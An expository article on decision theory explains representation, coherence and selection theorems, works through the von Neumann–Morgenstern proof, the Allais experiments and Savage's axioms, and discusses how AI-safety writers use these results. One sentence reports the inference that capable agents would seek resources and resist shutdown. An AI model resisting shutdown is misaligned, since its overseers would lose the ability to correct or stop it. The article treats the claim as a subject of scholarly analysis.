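# Representation theorems, coherence theorems and selection theorems for agents

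## What representation, coherence and selection theorems are

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit with its beliefs and desires. An agent here is anything that chooses among alternatives in pursuit of something, usually a person but sometimes a firm, an animal or a computer program. Much of the theory tries to derive a detailed picture of an agent from a few modest facts about it, using three kinds of result. A representation theorem is a proof that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms, then a utility function describes them, in some versions along with a set of probabilities. A coherence argument aims to show that an agent who breaks one of the axioms is liable to end up worse off by its own standards. A selection theorem is a result about which kinds of agent, or which structures inside agents, a process such as natural selection, market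 competition or machine learning favours in a broad class of environments.

Representation, coherence and selection theorems have different logical forms, and applying each to a real agent requires different evidence. They are easy to confuse because writers often cite all three to support the same conclusion, that capable agents maximise expected utility.

### Options, preferences and utility

An option is anything a theorist asks an agent to rank or choose. An outcome is what the agent ends up with. The theorist decides how much detail to include, so depending on the purpose, an outcome might be "a holiday in Cardiff" or "a holiday in Cardiff in the rain, having turned down Bangkok". A lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities that sum to one, such as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. A sure thing is a lottery that gives one outcome a probability of one.

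A preference relation ranks options. The usual practice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) follows, is to take "at least as preferred as" as basic and define the other relations from it. $A \succeq B$ means "A is at least as preferred as B". The agent strictly prefers A to B when $A \succeq B$ holds and $B \succeq A$ does not, and is indifferent between them when both hold. Indifference is therefore a judgement that the two options tie. The definitions also allow neither to hold, in which case the agent is not indifferent but has what philosophers call a preferential gap.

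A traveller might like Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least (the cities are the encyclopedia's). A utility function assigns a number to each city so that a more preferred city gets a higher number. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could get 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 10, or 0, 9 and 10. Only the order of the numbers is meaningful, so the second set doesn't mean that the traveller likes Cardiff ten times as much as Bangkok. For a finite set of options, such numbers exist exactly when the agent can compare every pair of options and the comparisons are transitive (if A is at least as preferred as B, and B as C, then A is at least as preferred as C). This is a small representation theorem. It derives the existence of the numbers from a condition on preferences, without assuming that the traveller consults them.

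Order alone gives out as soon as chance comes in. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i \, u(o_i)$$

Suppose someone offers the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a coin flip between Amsterdam and Cardiff. If Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff have utilities 0, 1 and 2, the flip has an expected utility of 1, the same as Bangkok. With utilities 0, 1 and 10, the flip has an expected utility of 5 and is better than Bangkok. With 0, 9 and 10, its expected utility is still 5, but it is worse than Bangkok. The ranking of the cities is the same in all three cases, so expected utility requires numbers whose differences are meaningful, as well as their order.

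The standard remedy is to ask the traveller about lotteries. The traveller might be indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be 3/4. If they are assigned 1 and 5, Bangkok must be 4. The two endpoints are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer, but Bangkok must always be three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Even these numbers don't show how two people compare. Two travellers may rank every lottery in the same way, and so share a utility function, even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

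This procedure assumes that the traveller ranks lotteries by their expected utility. A representation theorem for lotteries derives this assumption from axioms about preferences alone.

### Three kinds of claim

A representation theorem has the form "if the preferences satisfy the axioms, then there is a utility function that reproduces them under a stated rule." The rule is usually expected utility, and for the best-known theorems the converse also holds. The theorem establishes that this description exists when the axioms hold, but leaves open whether any actual agent satisfies them and whether anything bad happens to an agent that doesn't.

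A coherence argument has the form *if an agent's preferences violate an axiom, then in some situation the agent may choose a dominated strategy by acting on them*. A strategy is dominated when it is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Suppose the traveller has cyclic preferences, preferring Cardiff to Bangkok, Bangkok to Amsterdam and Amsterdam to Cardiff. Starting with a ticket to Cardiff, the traveller pays a euro to swap it for Amsterdam, another to swap that for Bangkok, and a third to get back to Cardiff. Refusing every trade would have left the traveller with the same ticket and three more euros.

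This result requires more than the cyclic ranking. Somebody must offer the trades, and the traveller must care about money and decide each swap by the ranking of the two tickets at hand, without looking ahead. These are assumptions about behaviour over a sequence of choices, which a representation theorem does not make.

Many writers on artificial intelligence call the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the classic representation theorem for lotteries, a "coherence theorem", which obscures the difference between the two kinds of theorem. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) does so in *Math for AI Safety*. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay written for the AI safety community, objects to this practice. It reserves the name for a theorem showing that any agent who cannot be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies, and finds that none of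 the usually cited results fits. The essay is plainly right about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which links axioms to a representation and includes nothing about losses. A reader may still want to use "coherence theorem" more loosely, and the choice of word matters little. But the step from "breaks an axiom" to "loses something" needs an argument with premises of its own, which is a reason to prefer the term "coherence argument".

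A selection theorem has the form "in environments of this class, this process favours agents with this property". The process acts on a population of agents or a range of possible designs, keeping some and discarding others. The conclusion describes what sort of agent to expect at the end, and it need not mention preferences. For example, it could be that the agents which succeed carry a world model, meaning information that predicts how their environment responds to what they do.

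A coherence argument can be turned into a selection argument by adding a selection process. In the usual version, which Levine sketches, an agent with intransitive preferences pays to trade around a cycle and ends up poorer, so over time competition may select for agents that an observer can model well as maximising some objective. This works only if something in the environment exploits the inconsistency, losing money affects which agents are selected, and the process can produce a change that removes the inconsistency.

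AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), from a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes that the arguments don't imply that advanced AI systems must obey the axioms, but that they do suggest a "non-zero pressure" towards coherence. That pressure could be weak, and its strength will depend on the process and the environment.

Together, the three would form one argument. Selection gives a reason to think that real agents avoid needless losses, and a coherence argument connects avoiding those losses with obeying the axioms. A representation theorem then shows that preferences that obey the axioms can be represented by a utility function, and this is the only step that is pure mathematics.

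### Three uses of a representation

Suppose an agent satisfies the axioms and someone has worked out its utility function. They can use that function in at least three ways.

The most cautious interpretation is to treat the utility function as a summary of behaviour. The agent chooses *as if* it were maximising these numbers, and that may be enough to predict its next choice, but an observer learns little from it about why the agent chooses as it does. In the holiday example, the order of preference happens to be reverse alphabetical, so the same utility function describes the choices among these three cities of a traveller who loves Cardiff for its castle and a traveller who always goes to the last city in the alphabet.

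A different use is to say what is rational, which the philosopher Lara Buchak calls the normative use in her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*. She explains that a representation theorem makes the instruction "maximise expected utility" equivalent to "have preferences that accord with the axioms", so people who disagree about the first can argue about the axioms one at a time. She adds that "maximise expected utility" can mean either "given the utility function you have, maximise its expectation" or "be such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise", and that the axioms are equivalent only to the second. If an agent has real desires apart from its preferences, it could satisfy the axioms perfectly and still be maximising something other than what it desires.

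The most ambitious use is to infer an agent's beliefs and desires from its preferences, which Buchak calls interpretive decision theory. Suppose someone wants a prize and does not care in itself which way a coin lands. If they are indifferent between winning the prize on heads and winning it on tails, an interpreter can infer that they have a degree of belief of one half in each. On this approach, utility and probability are supposed to correspond to something psychologically real. Buchak contrasts this with what she calls formalism, on which a utility function is just a convenient way of writing preferences down.

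The three uses differ in how they treat an agent who breaks an axiom. Buchak observes that psychologists and behavioural economists, who want to describe what people do, have largely given up expected utility because people depart from it in predictable ways. In the normative use, the same departures count against the people who make them. An interpreter looks for the coherent set of preferences closest to what the person does. For example, if someone gets up at seven most days to go running but occasionally sleeps through the alarm, an interpreter would naturally conclude that they prefer to run and sometimes slip.

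What counts as a preference also depends on how the theorem is used. Economists in the revealed preference tradition identify an agent's preferences with its choices or dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. An agent that has to pick between two options can hardly fail to have a preference on the first view, but it may have none on the second because it has formed no judgement.

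The claim about an agent's internals should be easier to check for a computer program than for a person, because engineers can inspect the program, but they still have to check. A recent theorem shows how to extract a model of the environment from an agent's competent behaviour. Levine points out that the theorem does not establish how the agent represents that model internally, or even whether it does. He also notes that when an observer knows neither the agent's goal nor its model, many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

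### Where the ideas came from

Expectation is an older idea than these theorems. As Buchak recounts, Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout in money, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with its utility, which he took to be the logarithm of a person's total wealth. Bernoulli's formula gave everyone the same utility function. In the modern theorems, each agent can have its own, which is recovered from its preferences.

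Frank Ramsey proved the first result of this kind in 1926, in "Truth and Probability". He wanted a way to measure degrees of belief, and his theorem yields both probabilities and values. In a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced the essay's psychological reading of probability with a reading of it as a condition of consistency. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944, second edition 1947) contains the theorem that made expected utility standard. The theorem applies to lotteries whose probabilities the agent already knows. In 1954, Leonard Savage dropped that requirement and derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences.

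People who study artificial agents took up this work to predict the behaviour of systems that nobody had built yet. If any sufficiently capable agent must look like an expected utility maximiser, a theorist can draw some conclusions about it without knowing its design. *There are no coherence theorems* traces the argument to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, who claimed to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities. Later writers inferred that such agents would probably seek resources and resist being shut down.

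When the argument moved from philosophy to AI safety, the question changed from whether rationality *requires* an agent to satisfy the axioms to whether advanced agents *will* satisfy them. An agent may fail to do what rationality requires, so a prediction that it will satisfy the axioms has to rest on some fact about how it came to exist. Besides competition, Levine offers as a candidate the fact that engineers commonly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores actions with a numerical reward and so builds an objective into the training process. But he warns that the trained agent often does not adopt that reward as its own goal.

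A theory of agents can begin with preferences or with the processes that produce agents. A theory that begins with preferences is very general, since the same axioms apply to a person, a company or a program. But somebody first has to supply a ranking of every option the theorem mentions, including options the agent will never meet. If we begin instead with processes such as evolution, markets and training runs, we can study what kinds of goal and world model they tend to produce, without assuming that a utility function is the right form for a goal. This requires assumptions about the process and the environment, and the conclusions apply only where those assumptions hold.

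## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, step by step

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which rankings of lotteries expected utility can describe. Their theorem starts with a finite set of outcomes and a ranking of every possible lottery over them. The prizes in a lottery can be other lotteries, and $pL + (1-p)M$ means facing lottery $L$ with probability $p$ and lottery $M$ otherwise. The theorem treats this compound lottery as the same option as the one-stage lottery that gives every outcome the same overall probability. For example, if a coin flip gives the traveller Cardiff on heads and another flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam on tails, that is the same option as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.

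### The four axioms

Different authors state the axioms slightly differently. The versions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). $L$, $M$ and $N$ can be any lotteries.

Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries:

$$L \succeq M \quad\text{or}\quad M \succeq L$$

The completeness axiom rules out preferential gaps. Suppose a donor cannot rank a programme that teaches two more people to read against one that lets two more people live to sixty. If the donor were indifferent, any small improvement to the reading programme, such as a free book for each pupil, would make the donor prefer it. If the donor is just as undecided after the free books are added, the donor has a preferential gap and violates the axiom.

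Transitivity links comparisons together:

$$\text{if } L \succeq M \text{ and } M \succeq N, \text{ then } L \succeq N$$

Transitivity forbids cycles of strict preference. It also forbids preferring the first option in a sequence to the last while being indifferent between each option and the next. Someone who cannot taste a single grain of sugar may violate this second condition. Given a thousand cups of coffee, each one grain sweeter than the one before, they may be indifferent between each cup and the next but still prefer the first to the thousandth.

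The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a challenge to the axiom that it associates with Larry Temkin: people may judge different pairs of options by different features. A buyer might compare cars A and B by speed, B and C by safety, and A and C by beauty, and the resulting preferences may not be transitive. John Broome answers that the desirability of a fully described car should not depend on which car it is compared with.

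Continuity concerns an option that lies between two others:

$$\text{if } L \succeq M \succeq N, \text{ then } M \sim pL + (1-p)N \text{ for some } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Here $\sim$ means indifference. The axiom forbids outcomes that are infinitely good or bad compared with the others. If eternal life has infinite value, as in Pascal's wager, then any chance of it above zero is better than every ordinary good, and no probability makes the two equally good. Absolute priorities also violate the axiom. Suppose a hospital always puts saving a life first and uses cost only to break ties. It would give up any amount of money for the slightest chance of saving a life, so it considers no chance of saving a life exactly as good as saving $10.

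Many people think they have such a priority themselves and say they would not take any chance of dying, however small, for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would probably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death.

Independence deals with mixtures. For every $N$ and every $p$ above 0 and up to 1:

$$L \succeq M \iff pL + (1-p)N \;\succeq\; pM + (1-p)N$$

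If the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, they must also prefer a 60% chance of Bangkok and a 40% chance of Cardiff to a 60% chance of Amsterdam and a 40% chance of Cardiff. The usual defence of this requirement is that the traveller only goes on one holiday. In the 40% of cases that lead to Cardiff, the two options give the same result, so any reason to choose between them must come from the other 60%.

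The independence axiom rules out preferences that depend on how the possible prizes in a lottery combine. A parent with one toy and two children might be indifferent between giving it to the older child and giving it to the younger, but prefer to flip a coin because that is fairer. If the only outcomes are "the older child has the toy" and "the younger child has the toy", this preference violates the axiom, because someone who is indifferent between two options must also be indifferent between either one and a mixture of the two.

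The independence axiom has to hold in both directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory states only the direction from left to right, which is too weak for the theorem. Suppose the only outcomes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and an agent is indifferent among all lotteries with any chance of Cardiff, but ranks Amsterdam for certain below them. These preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and the left-to-right half of independence. But no expected utility function fits them, because a 1% chance of Cardiff ties with Cardiff for certain. *There are no coherence theorems* avoids the problem by stating independence for strict preference. If $L$ is strictly better than $M$, then $L$ mixed with $N$ must be strictly better than $M$ mixed with $N$ in the same proportion.

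### Building the utility function

The proof shows how to find the agent's utility function. Suppose a raffle has three possible prizes, an apartment (A), a boat (B) and a camera (C), and a ticket holder prefers A to B and B to C. As with Cardiff and Amsterdam, the first step is to give the best outcome, A, a utility of 1 and the worst, C, a utility of 0.

$$u(A) = 1, \qquad u(C) = 0$$

Let $S(p)$ be the lottery that gives the best outcome, the apartment (A), with probability $p$ and the worst outcome, the camera (C), with probability $1-p$. We will measure other outcomes against these lotteries, so we need to know that the agent always prefers a higher chance of the apartment. Both $S(0.6)$ and $S(0.5)$ give the apartment in 50% of cases and the camera in 40%. In the remaining 10%, $S(0.6)$ gives the apartment and $S(0.5)$ gives the camera. The agent prefers the apartment to the camera,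 so by independence it prefers $S(0.6)$ to $S(0.5)$. The same reasoning works for any two probabilities.

Next, place the boat on the rod. By continuity, there is some $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between the boat for certain and $S(p)$. There can only be one such $p$, because a higher one would make the lottery better than the boat and a lower one would make it worse. An interviewer could find it by starting with a small chance of the apartment and raising it until the agent no longer cares which option it gets. Suppose this happens at 0.7:

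$$B \sim 0.7A + 0.3C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u(B) = 0.7$$

So far there are only three numbers, one for each prize. To see how they rank lotteries, compare an even chance of the apartment and the camera with a lottery that gives the boat with probability 0.8 and the camera with probability 0.2. The even chance is already on the rod, at $S(0.5)$. The boat lottery isn't, but by independence we can replace the boat inside it with something the agent likes equally well:

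$$0.8B + 0.2C \;\sim\; 0.8\,(0.7A + 0.3C) + 0.2C \;=\; 0.56A + 0.44C$$

The last step multiplies the probabilities, because the theorem treats a compound lottery and its one-stage equivalent as the same option. The agent is indifferent between the boat lottery and $S(0.56)$ and prefers $S(0.56)$ to the even chance, $S(0.5)$, so by transitivity it prefers the boat lottery to the even chance. The boat lottery's expected utility is $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.56$, and the even chance's is 0.50. An agent who judged the boat equal to $S(0.7)$ and then chose the even chance over the boat lottery would violate one of the axioms.

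The calculation works for any lottery over any finite number of outcomes. Find the point on the rod that matches each outcome, replace the outcomes one at a time, and add up the chances of the best outcome. If $L$ gives outcome $o_i$ with probability $p_i$, the result is

$$L \;\sim\; S\Big(\sum_i p_i\,u(o_i)\Big) = S\big(EU(L)\big)$$

The expected utility of a lottery is therefore a probability. It is the chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, that the agent considers exactly as good as the lottery. Since more chance of the best outcome is always better, one lottery is at least as preferred as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. (If the best and worst outcomes tie, the agent is indifferent to everything, and any constant function will do.)

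Independence makes the formula a weighted sum. Without it, the boat could be worth 0.7 by itself and a different amount inside a lottery, depending on the other prizes, so there would be no single number to multiply by 0.8.

The converse is easier to prove. An agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility automatically satisfies all four axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because numbers always stand in an order. Continuity holds because $EU(S(p))$ moves smoothly as $p$ changes, and a mixture of any other two lotteries behaves in the same way. For independence, write out the expected utilities of the two mixtures:

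$$p\,EU(L) + (1-p)\,EU(N) \;\geq\; p\,EU(M) + (1-p)\,EU(N)$$

The term containing $N$ cancels, leaving the comparison between $L$ and $M$.

### How much the numbers mean

Someone else might start with 50 for the apartment and 10 for the camera. The boat must still tie with a 0.7 chance of the apartment, so its utility must be $0.7 \times 50 + 0.3 \times 10 = 38$. The boat lottery then has an expected utility of 32.4 and the even chance has 30, so the ranking is unchanged. In general, if $v$ is any other function whose expectation reproduces the same preferences, then

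$$v(o) = u(o)\,v(A) + \big(1 - u(o)\big)\,v(C) = a\,u(o) + b$$

with $a = v(A) - v(C)$, which is positive, and $b = v(C)$. The utility function is therefore unique up to a positive scale and a constant. Ratios of differences survive the change of scale. On either one, the step from camera to boat is 7/3 as large as the step from boat to apartment. A change that preserves only the order of the outcomes can alter the ranking of lotteries, as it did with the three sets of numbers for the holiday cities.

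The 0.7 also reflects both how much the ticket holder likes the boat and how they feel about taking risks, which we might want to separate. A person who dislikes gambling will want a high chance of the apartment before giving up a guaranteed boat, so their utility for the boat will be high even if their feelings about the three prizes are ordinary. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this, remarking that they had practically defined utility as the quantity for which taking expectations is legitimate.

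The theorem allows someone with savings of $1,000 to refuse to stake them on a 20% chance of $10,000, although the gamble is worth $2,000 on average. If $0 has a utility of 0 and $10,000 has a utility of 1, the refusal only requires that $1,000 have a utility of at least 0.2. Utilities can be found to fit any single choice between a certain sum and a gamble, so an experimenter needs at least two choices to show that someone violates independence.

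### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that does this. In the first, a person chooses between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, the person chooses between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise. The table shows each option as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs.

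| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million for certain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble with a 1% chance of nothing | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| 11% chance of 100 million | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 10% chance of 500 million | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people take the certain 100 million, and also prefer a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million. Suppose that a utility function over money describes someone with these preferences. Taking the certain money means that

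$$u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.89\,u(100) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Subtracting $0.89\,u(100)$ from both sides gives

$$0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

Preferring the 10% chance of 500 million means that

$$0.10\,u(500) + 0.90\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(100) + 0.89\,u(0)$$

Subtracting $0.89\,u(0)$ from both sides gives

$$0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(100)$$

This is the opposite of the inequality that came from taking the certain money. The contradiction does not depend on the values of $u(0)$, $u(100)$ and $u(500)$, so assuming the person is more cautious about money doesn't remove it. The table shows that the person violates the independence axiom. Tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize whichever option the person picks, 100 million in one choice and nothing in the other. Under independence, that shared prize should not affect the person's preference, and without it the two choices are identical.

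A common explanation is that people give special weight to certainty: why risk ending up with nothing when a fortune is guaranteed? When the likely result is nothing anyway, an extra percentage point of risk seems a small price for a much bigger prize. Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) propose instead that people dislike any chance of receiving nothing. Their laboratory experiments supported this "zero effect" and found weak or no evidence of a special attraction to certainty. The algebra shows that a very low utility for receiving nothing could not produce the Allais pattern. The mere presence of that possibility would have to count against a lottery, over and above its probability times its utility. (One can also restore the axiom by counting "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" as a different outcome from plain "nothing".)

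### How often people break independence

In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed data from 81 experiments in 29 studies and called the Allais pattern "a fragile empirical finding". Economists had long regarded it as a solid experimental fact. The pattern was significantly more common than its reverse (taking the gamble in the first choice and the likelier, smaller prize in the second) in 38 of the experiments. The reverse was more common in 16, and the difference was not significant in the other 27.

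The details of the experiment make a large difference. In a manuscript version of the analysis, Blavatskyy and colleagues list the results of each experiment, including three by the economist John Conlisk from 1989 and one by Baillon and colleagues from 2016:

| Experiment | Observations | Fit expected utility | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conlisk, huge imaginary prizes | 236 | 49.6% | 43.6% | 6.8% |
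| Conlisk, the same lotteries shown in stages | 212 | 72.2% | 10.8% | 17.0% |
| Conlisk, small real prizes | 49 | 89.8% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| Baillon and colleagues, small real prizes | 155 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 56.2% |

Across the whole data set, the Allais pattern was about twice as common with imaginary prizes as with real ones. It was also more common when the middle prize was close to the top prize. The reverse pattern tended to appear when the gamble split part of the middle prize's probability roughly equally between the top prize and no prize, as in the experiment by Baillon and colleagues. In Allais's own gamble, the top prize is ten times as likely as no prize.

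These results support expected utility less than the word "fragile" suggests. The reverse pattern violates independence just as the Allais pattern does, so people in the experiment by Baillon and colleagues violated the axiom more often than those who faced Conlisk's hypothetical millions. Someone choosing at random would give answers consistent with expected utility half the time, so 49.6% is about what chance would produce. However, nine out of ten people made consistent choices in Conlisk's experiment with small real prizes.

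Conlisk's staged version raises a different problem, because people's choices changed even though the lotteries had the same overall probabilities in both presentations. The theorem treats such lotteries as the same option, so a ranking of probability distributions can't describe the change.

Allais gave a second example, now called the common-ratio effect. In a later version with smaller amounts, many people choose $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The chances of winning in the second pair of lotteries are a quarter of those in the first, so independence requires the same choice in both. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) reports this effect in 85 of 143 experimental designs, no effect in 43, and the reverse in 15.

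Part of this could be random error. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so a person who sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them when the probabilities are small. An expected utility maximiser who usually picks the certain $3,000 would then often choose the 20% chance over the 25% chance by mistake, which would look like the common-ratio effect.

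Economists still disagree about how to allow for this. McGranaghan and colleagues proposed asking people to value lotteries instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common-ratio effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, argue that valuation tests are biased even if people follow expected utility. They propose a stricter test based on pairs of choices and prove it is unbiased under common models of random choice. Applying it to existing data, they still find the effect highly prevalent.

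The experiments show that we can't assume independence when describing a real agent, even one that understands the options and has every reason to choose well. They don't contradict the theorem, which is about agents that satisfy the axioms, and they don't show that people ought to satisfy them. Allais wanted to argue about what it is reasonable to prefer, and his choices didn't become mainly evidence about behaviour until the late 1970s.

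### What the theorem takes as given

Applying the theorem requires a fixed set of outcomes, known probabilities, and a ranking of every lottery over those outcomes. It also means considering the agent's preferences at a single moment and ignoring the time and effort it takes to remember and calculate. The proof uses some of these conditions directly, but others become assumptions only when someone claims that a particular agent fits the theorem.

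The proof relies on a fixed set of outcomes when it replaces the boat with a point on the measuring rod, because this works only if the boat is the same outcome in every lottery. The person applying the theorem decides how finely to describe the outcomes. Because the set of outcomes is also finite, it has a best and a worst member, and every expected utility is finite. Mathematicians have extended the theorem to infinite sets of outcomes, but that requires care. In the St Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if the first head comes on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. If utility is proportional to money, the game has infinite expected utility. Adding a dollar to every prize makes the game plainly better, but its expected utility is still infinite.

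The probabilities are given as part of the options. When the proof multiplies 0.8 by 0.7, the step doesn't depend on where those numbers came from or whether the agent believes them. This is harmless in a raffle with a known number of tickets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit. Even with good weather records, she has to judge how reliable the data are and whether they apply to that day. She must turn those judgements into probabilities before she can use the theorem.

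The theorem's largest input is a ranking of every lottery. Even with three outcomes there are infinitely many lotteries, and the axioms apply to all of them. But measuring the utility function takes far fewer judgements. Once we know the best and worst outcomes, we need one indifference judgement for each of the others, so the single number 0.7 was enough for the raffle. The axioms then fix the ranking of all other lotteries. This makes the theorem useful for prediction, but it also makes the predictions risky, since most of them concern lotteries that nobody has offered the agent.

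Time does not appear in the proof, and all the comparisons belong to one preference relation. An experimenter who asks a person to make two choices in sequence therefore has to assume that the person's preferences stayed the same in between. The theorem also leaves out any delay between the stages of a compound lottery, and any pleasure or anxiety the agent might feel while waiting for the second draw.

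The theorem also leaves out memory. The preference relation depends only on the two lotteries being compared, so a single relation over a boat and a camera cannot describe an agent whose choice between those prizes depends on what it turned down yesterday. The proof does not need to assume that remembering takes no resources, because nothing in it requires the agent to remember anything. People introduce that assumption when they use the theorem to describe an agent acting over time.

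Anyone applying the theorem also has to consider the agent's computing limits, because the proof starts with a finished ranking and does not cover how the agent arrived at it. Levine regards the assumption of unlimited computing as a serious drawback of the classical picture, in which an agent updates its beliefs exactly and picks the best plan from an exponentially large number of possible futures. An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of twenty steps has $10^{20}$ possible sequences of actions. It can satisfy the axioms without calculating an expected utility for each one, because the theorem only requires it to choose *as if* it did. But its choices have to be consistent, and an agent that relies on shortcuts may rank the same two lotteries differently depending on which shortcut it uses.

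## Savage and Jeffrey–Bolker: what an agent must have preferences about

The mountaineer had to supply her own probabilities to use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Leonard Savage showed that if her preferences meet certain axioms, they determine both her probabilities and her utilities. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory in which preferences over a different kind of option nearly determine both. The two theories use similar formulas and differ mainly in what the agent has to rank.

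### Savage's acts

In the revised edition of his 1954 book *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) describes a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state describes every relevant aspect of whatever the person is uncertain about, and an event is a set of states. A consequence, or outcome, is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state.

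In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

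If we already knew the cook's probabilities and utilities, we could calculate the expected utility of an act $f$ from

$$U(f) = \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s))$$

Suppose a six-egg omelet has utility 10, a five-egg omelet 8, and no omelet 0. Washing a saucer subtracts 1, and wasting a good egg subtracts 0.5. If $p$ is the probability that the sixth egg is good, breaking it into the bowl has expected utility $10p$, breaking it into the saucer $7 + 2p$, and throwing it away $8 - 0.5p$. The cook should throw the egg away if $p$ is below 0.4, break it into the saucer if $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.875, and break it into the bowl if $p$ is higher.

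An observer who sees the cook reach for the saucer can't tell from that alone whether the cook doubts the egg or would hate to lose the other five. Savage separates belief from desire by using preferences among many more acts than these three.

### Reading beliefs from bets

Savage imagines someone who has just taken a brown egg and a white egg from the refrigerator. He offers them a dollar if the egg they pick turns out to be good. He also promises to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens, so that the person has no other reason to care which egg is rotten. If they pick the brown egg, Savage concludes that they consider it more likely to be good than the white one.

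The general definition uses two outcomes, a prize $X$ and something worse, $Y$. Let $f$ be the act that gives $X$ if event $E$ happens and $Y$ otherwise, and let $g$ give $X$ if $F$ happens and $Y$ otherwise. Then

$$E \text{ is judged at least as likely as } F \iff f \succeq g$$

This works as a definition of belief only if the size of the prize makes no difference, so Savage adds an axiom to that effect. He admits that a real person might bet one way for a penny and another way for a dollar, because a penny isn't worth much thought. He deals with this by pretending that thinking takes no effort. One could instead treat thinking as another act to choose, but he suspects that this would lead to an infinite regress.

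His best-known axiom comes from what he calls the sure-thing principle. A businessman is considering buying a property and thinks the next presidential election is relevant. He works out that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without waiting to find out. The formal axiom concerns four acts:

| Act | $E$ happens | $E$ does not happen |
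| --- | --- | --- |
| $f$ | $X$ | $Z$ |
| $g$ | $Y$ | $Z$ |
| $f'$ | $X$ | $W$ |
| $g'$ | $Y$ | $W$ |

If the agent likes $g$ at least as much as $f$, it must like $g'$ at least as much as $f'$. This is the independence axiom with events in place of probabilities, since the acts in each pair differ only when $E$ happens. The Allais choices violate it too.

The sure-thing principle also makes judgements of likelihood behave like probabilities. Suppose the cook would rather bet on $E$ than on $F$, and $G$ is an event that can't happen together with either. Both bets pay $Y$ when $G$ happens, and if we change that payment to $X$ in both, the cook's preference between them has to stay the same. So the cook must also judge "$E$ or $G$" more likely than "$F$ or $G$".

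To get numerical probabilities, we need Savage's last axiom, which says that the agent can split the states into events so unlikely that attaching any given outcome to one of them won't reverse a strict preference. For example, ten tosses of a coin that the agent considers fair can come out in 1,024 equally likely sequences. If the cook would rather bet on the sixth egg being good than on 921 of those sequences, but would rather bet on 922 of them than on the egg, the cook's probability that the egg is good is between 921/1024 and 922/1024, or about 0.9. Twenty tosses would narrow the range about a thousandfold.

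Once every event has a probability, each act amounts to a lottery, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supplies the utilities. Savage's theorem says that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function up to the choice of zero and unit, such that the agent ranks acts by $U(f)$. (The axioms not yet mentioned are completeness and transitivity, a requirement that the agent is not indifferent to everything, and one about outcomes and states that causes most of the trouble below.)

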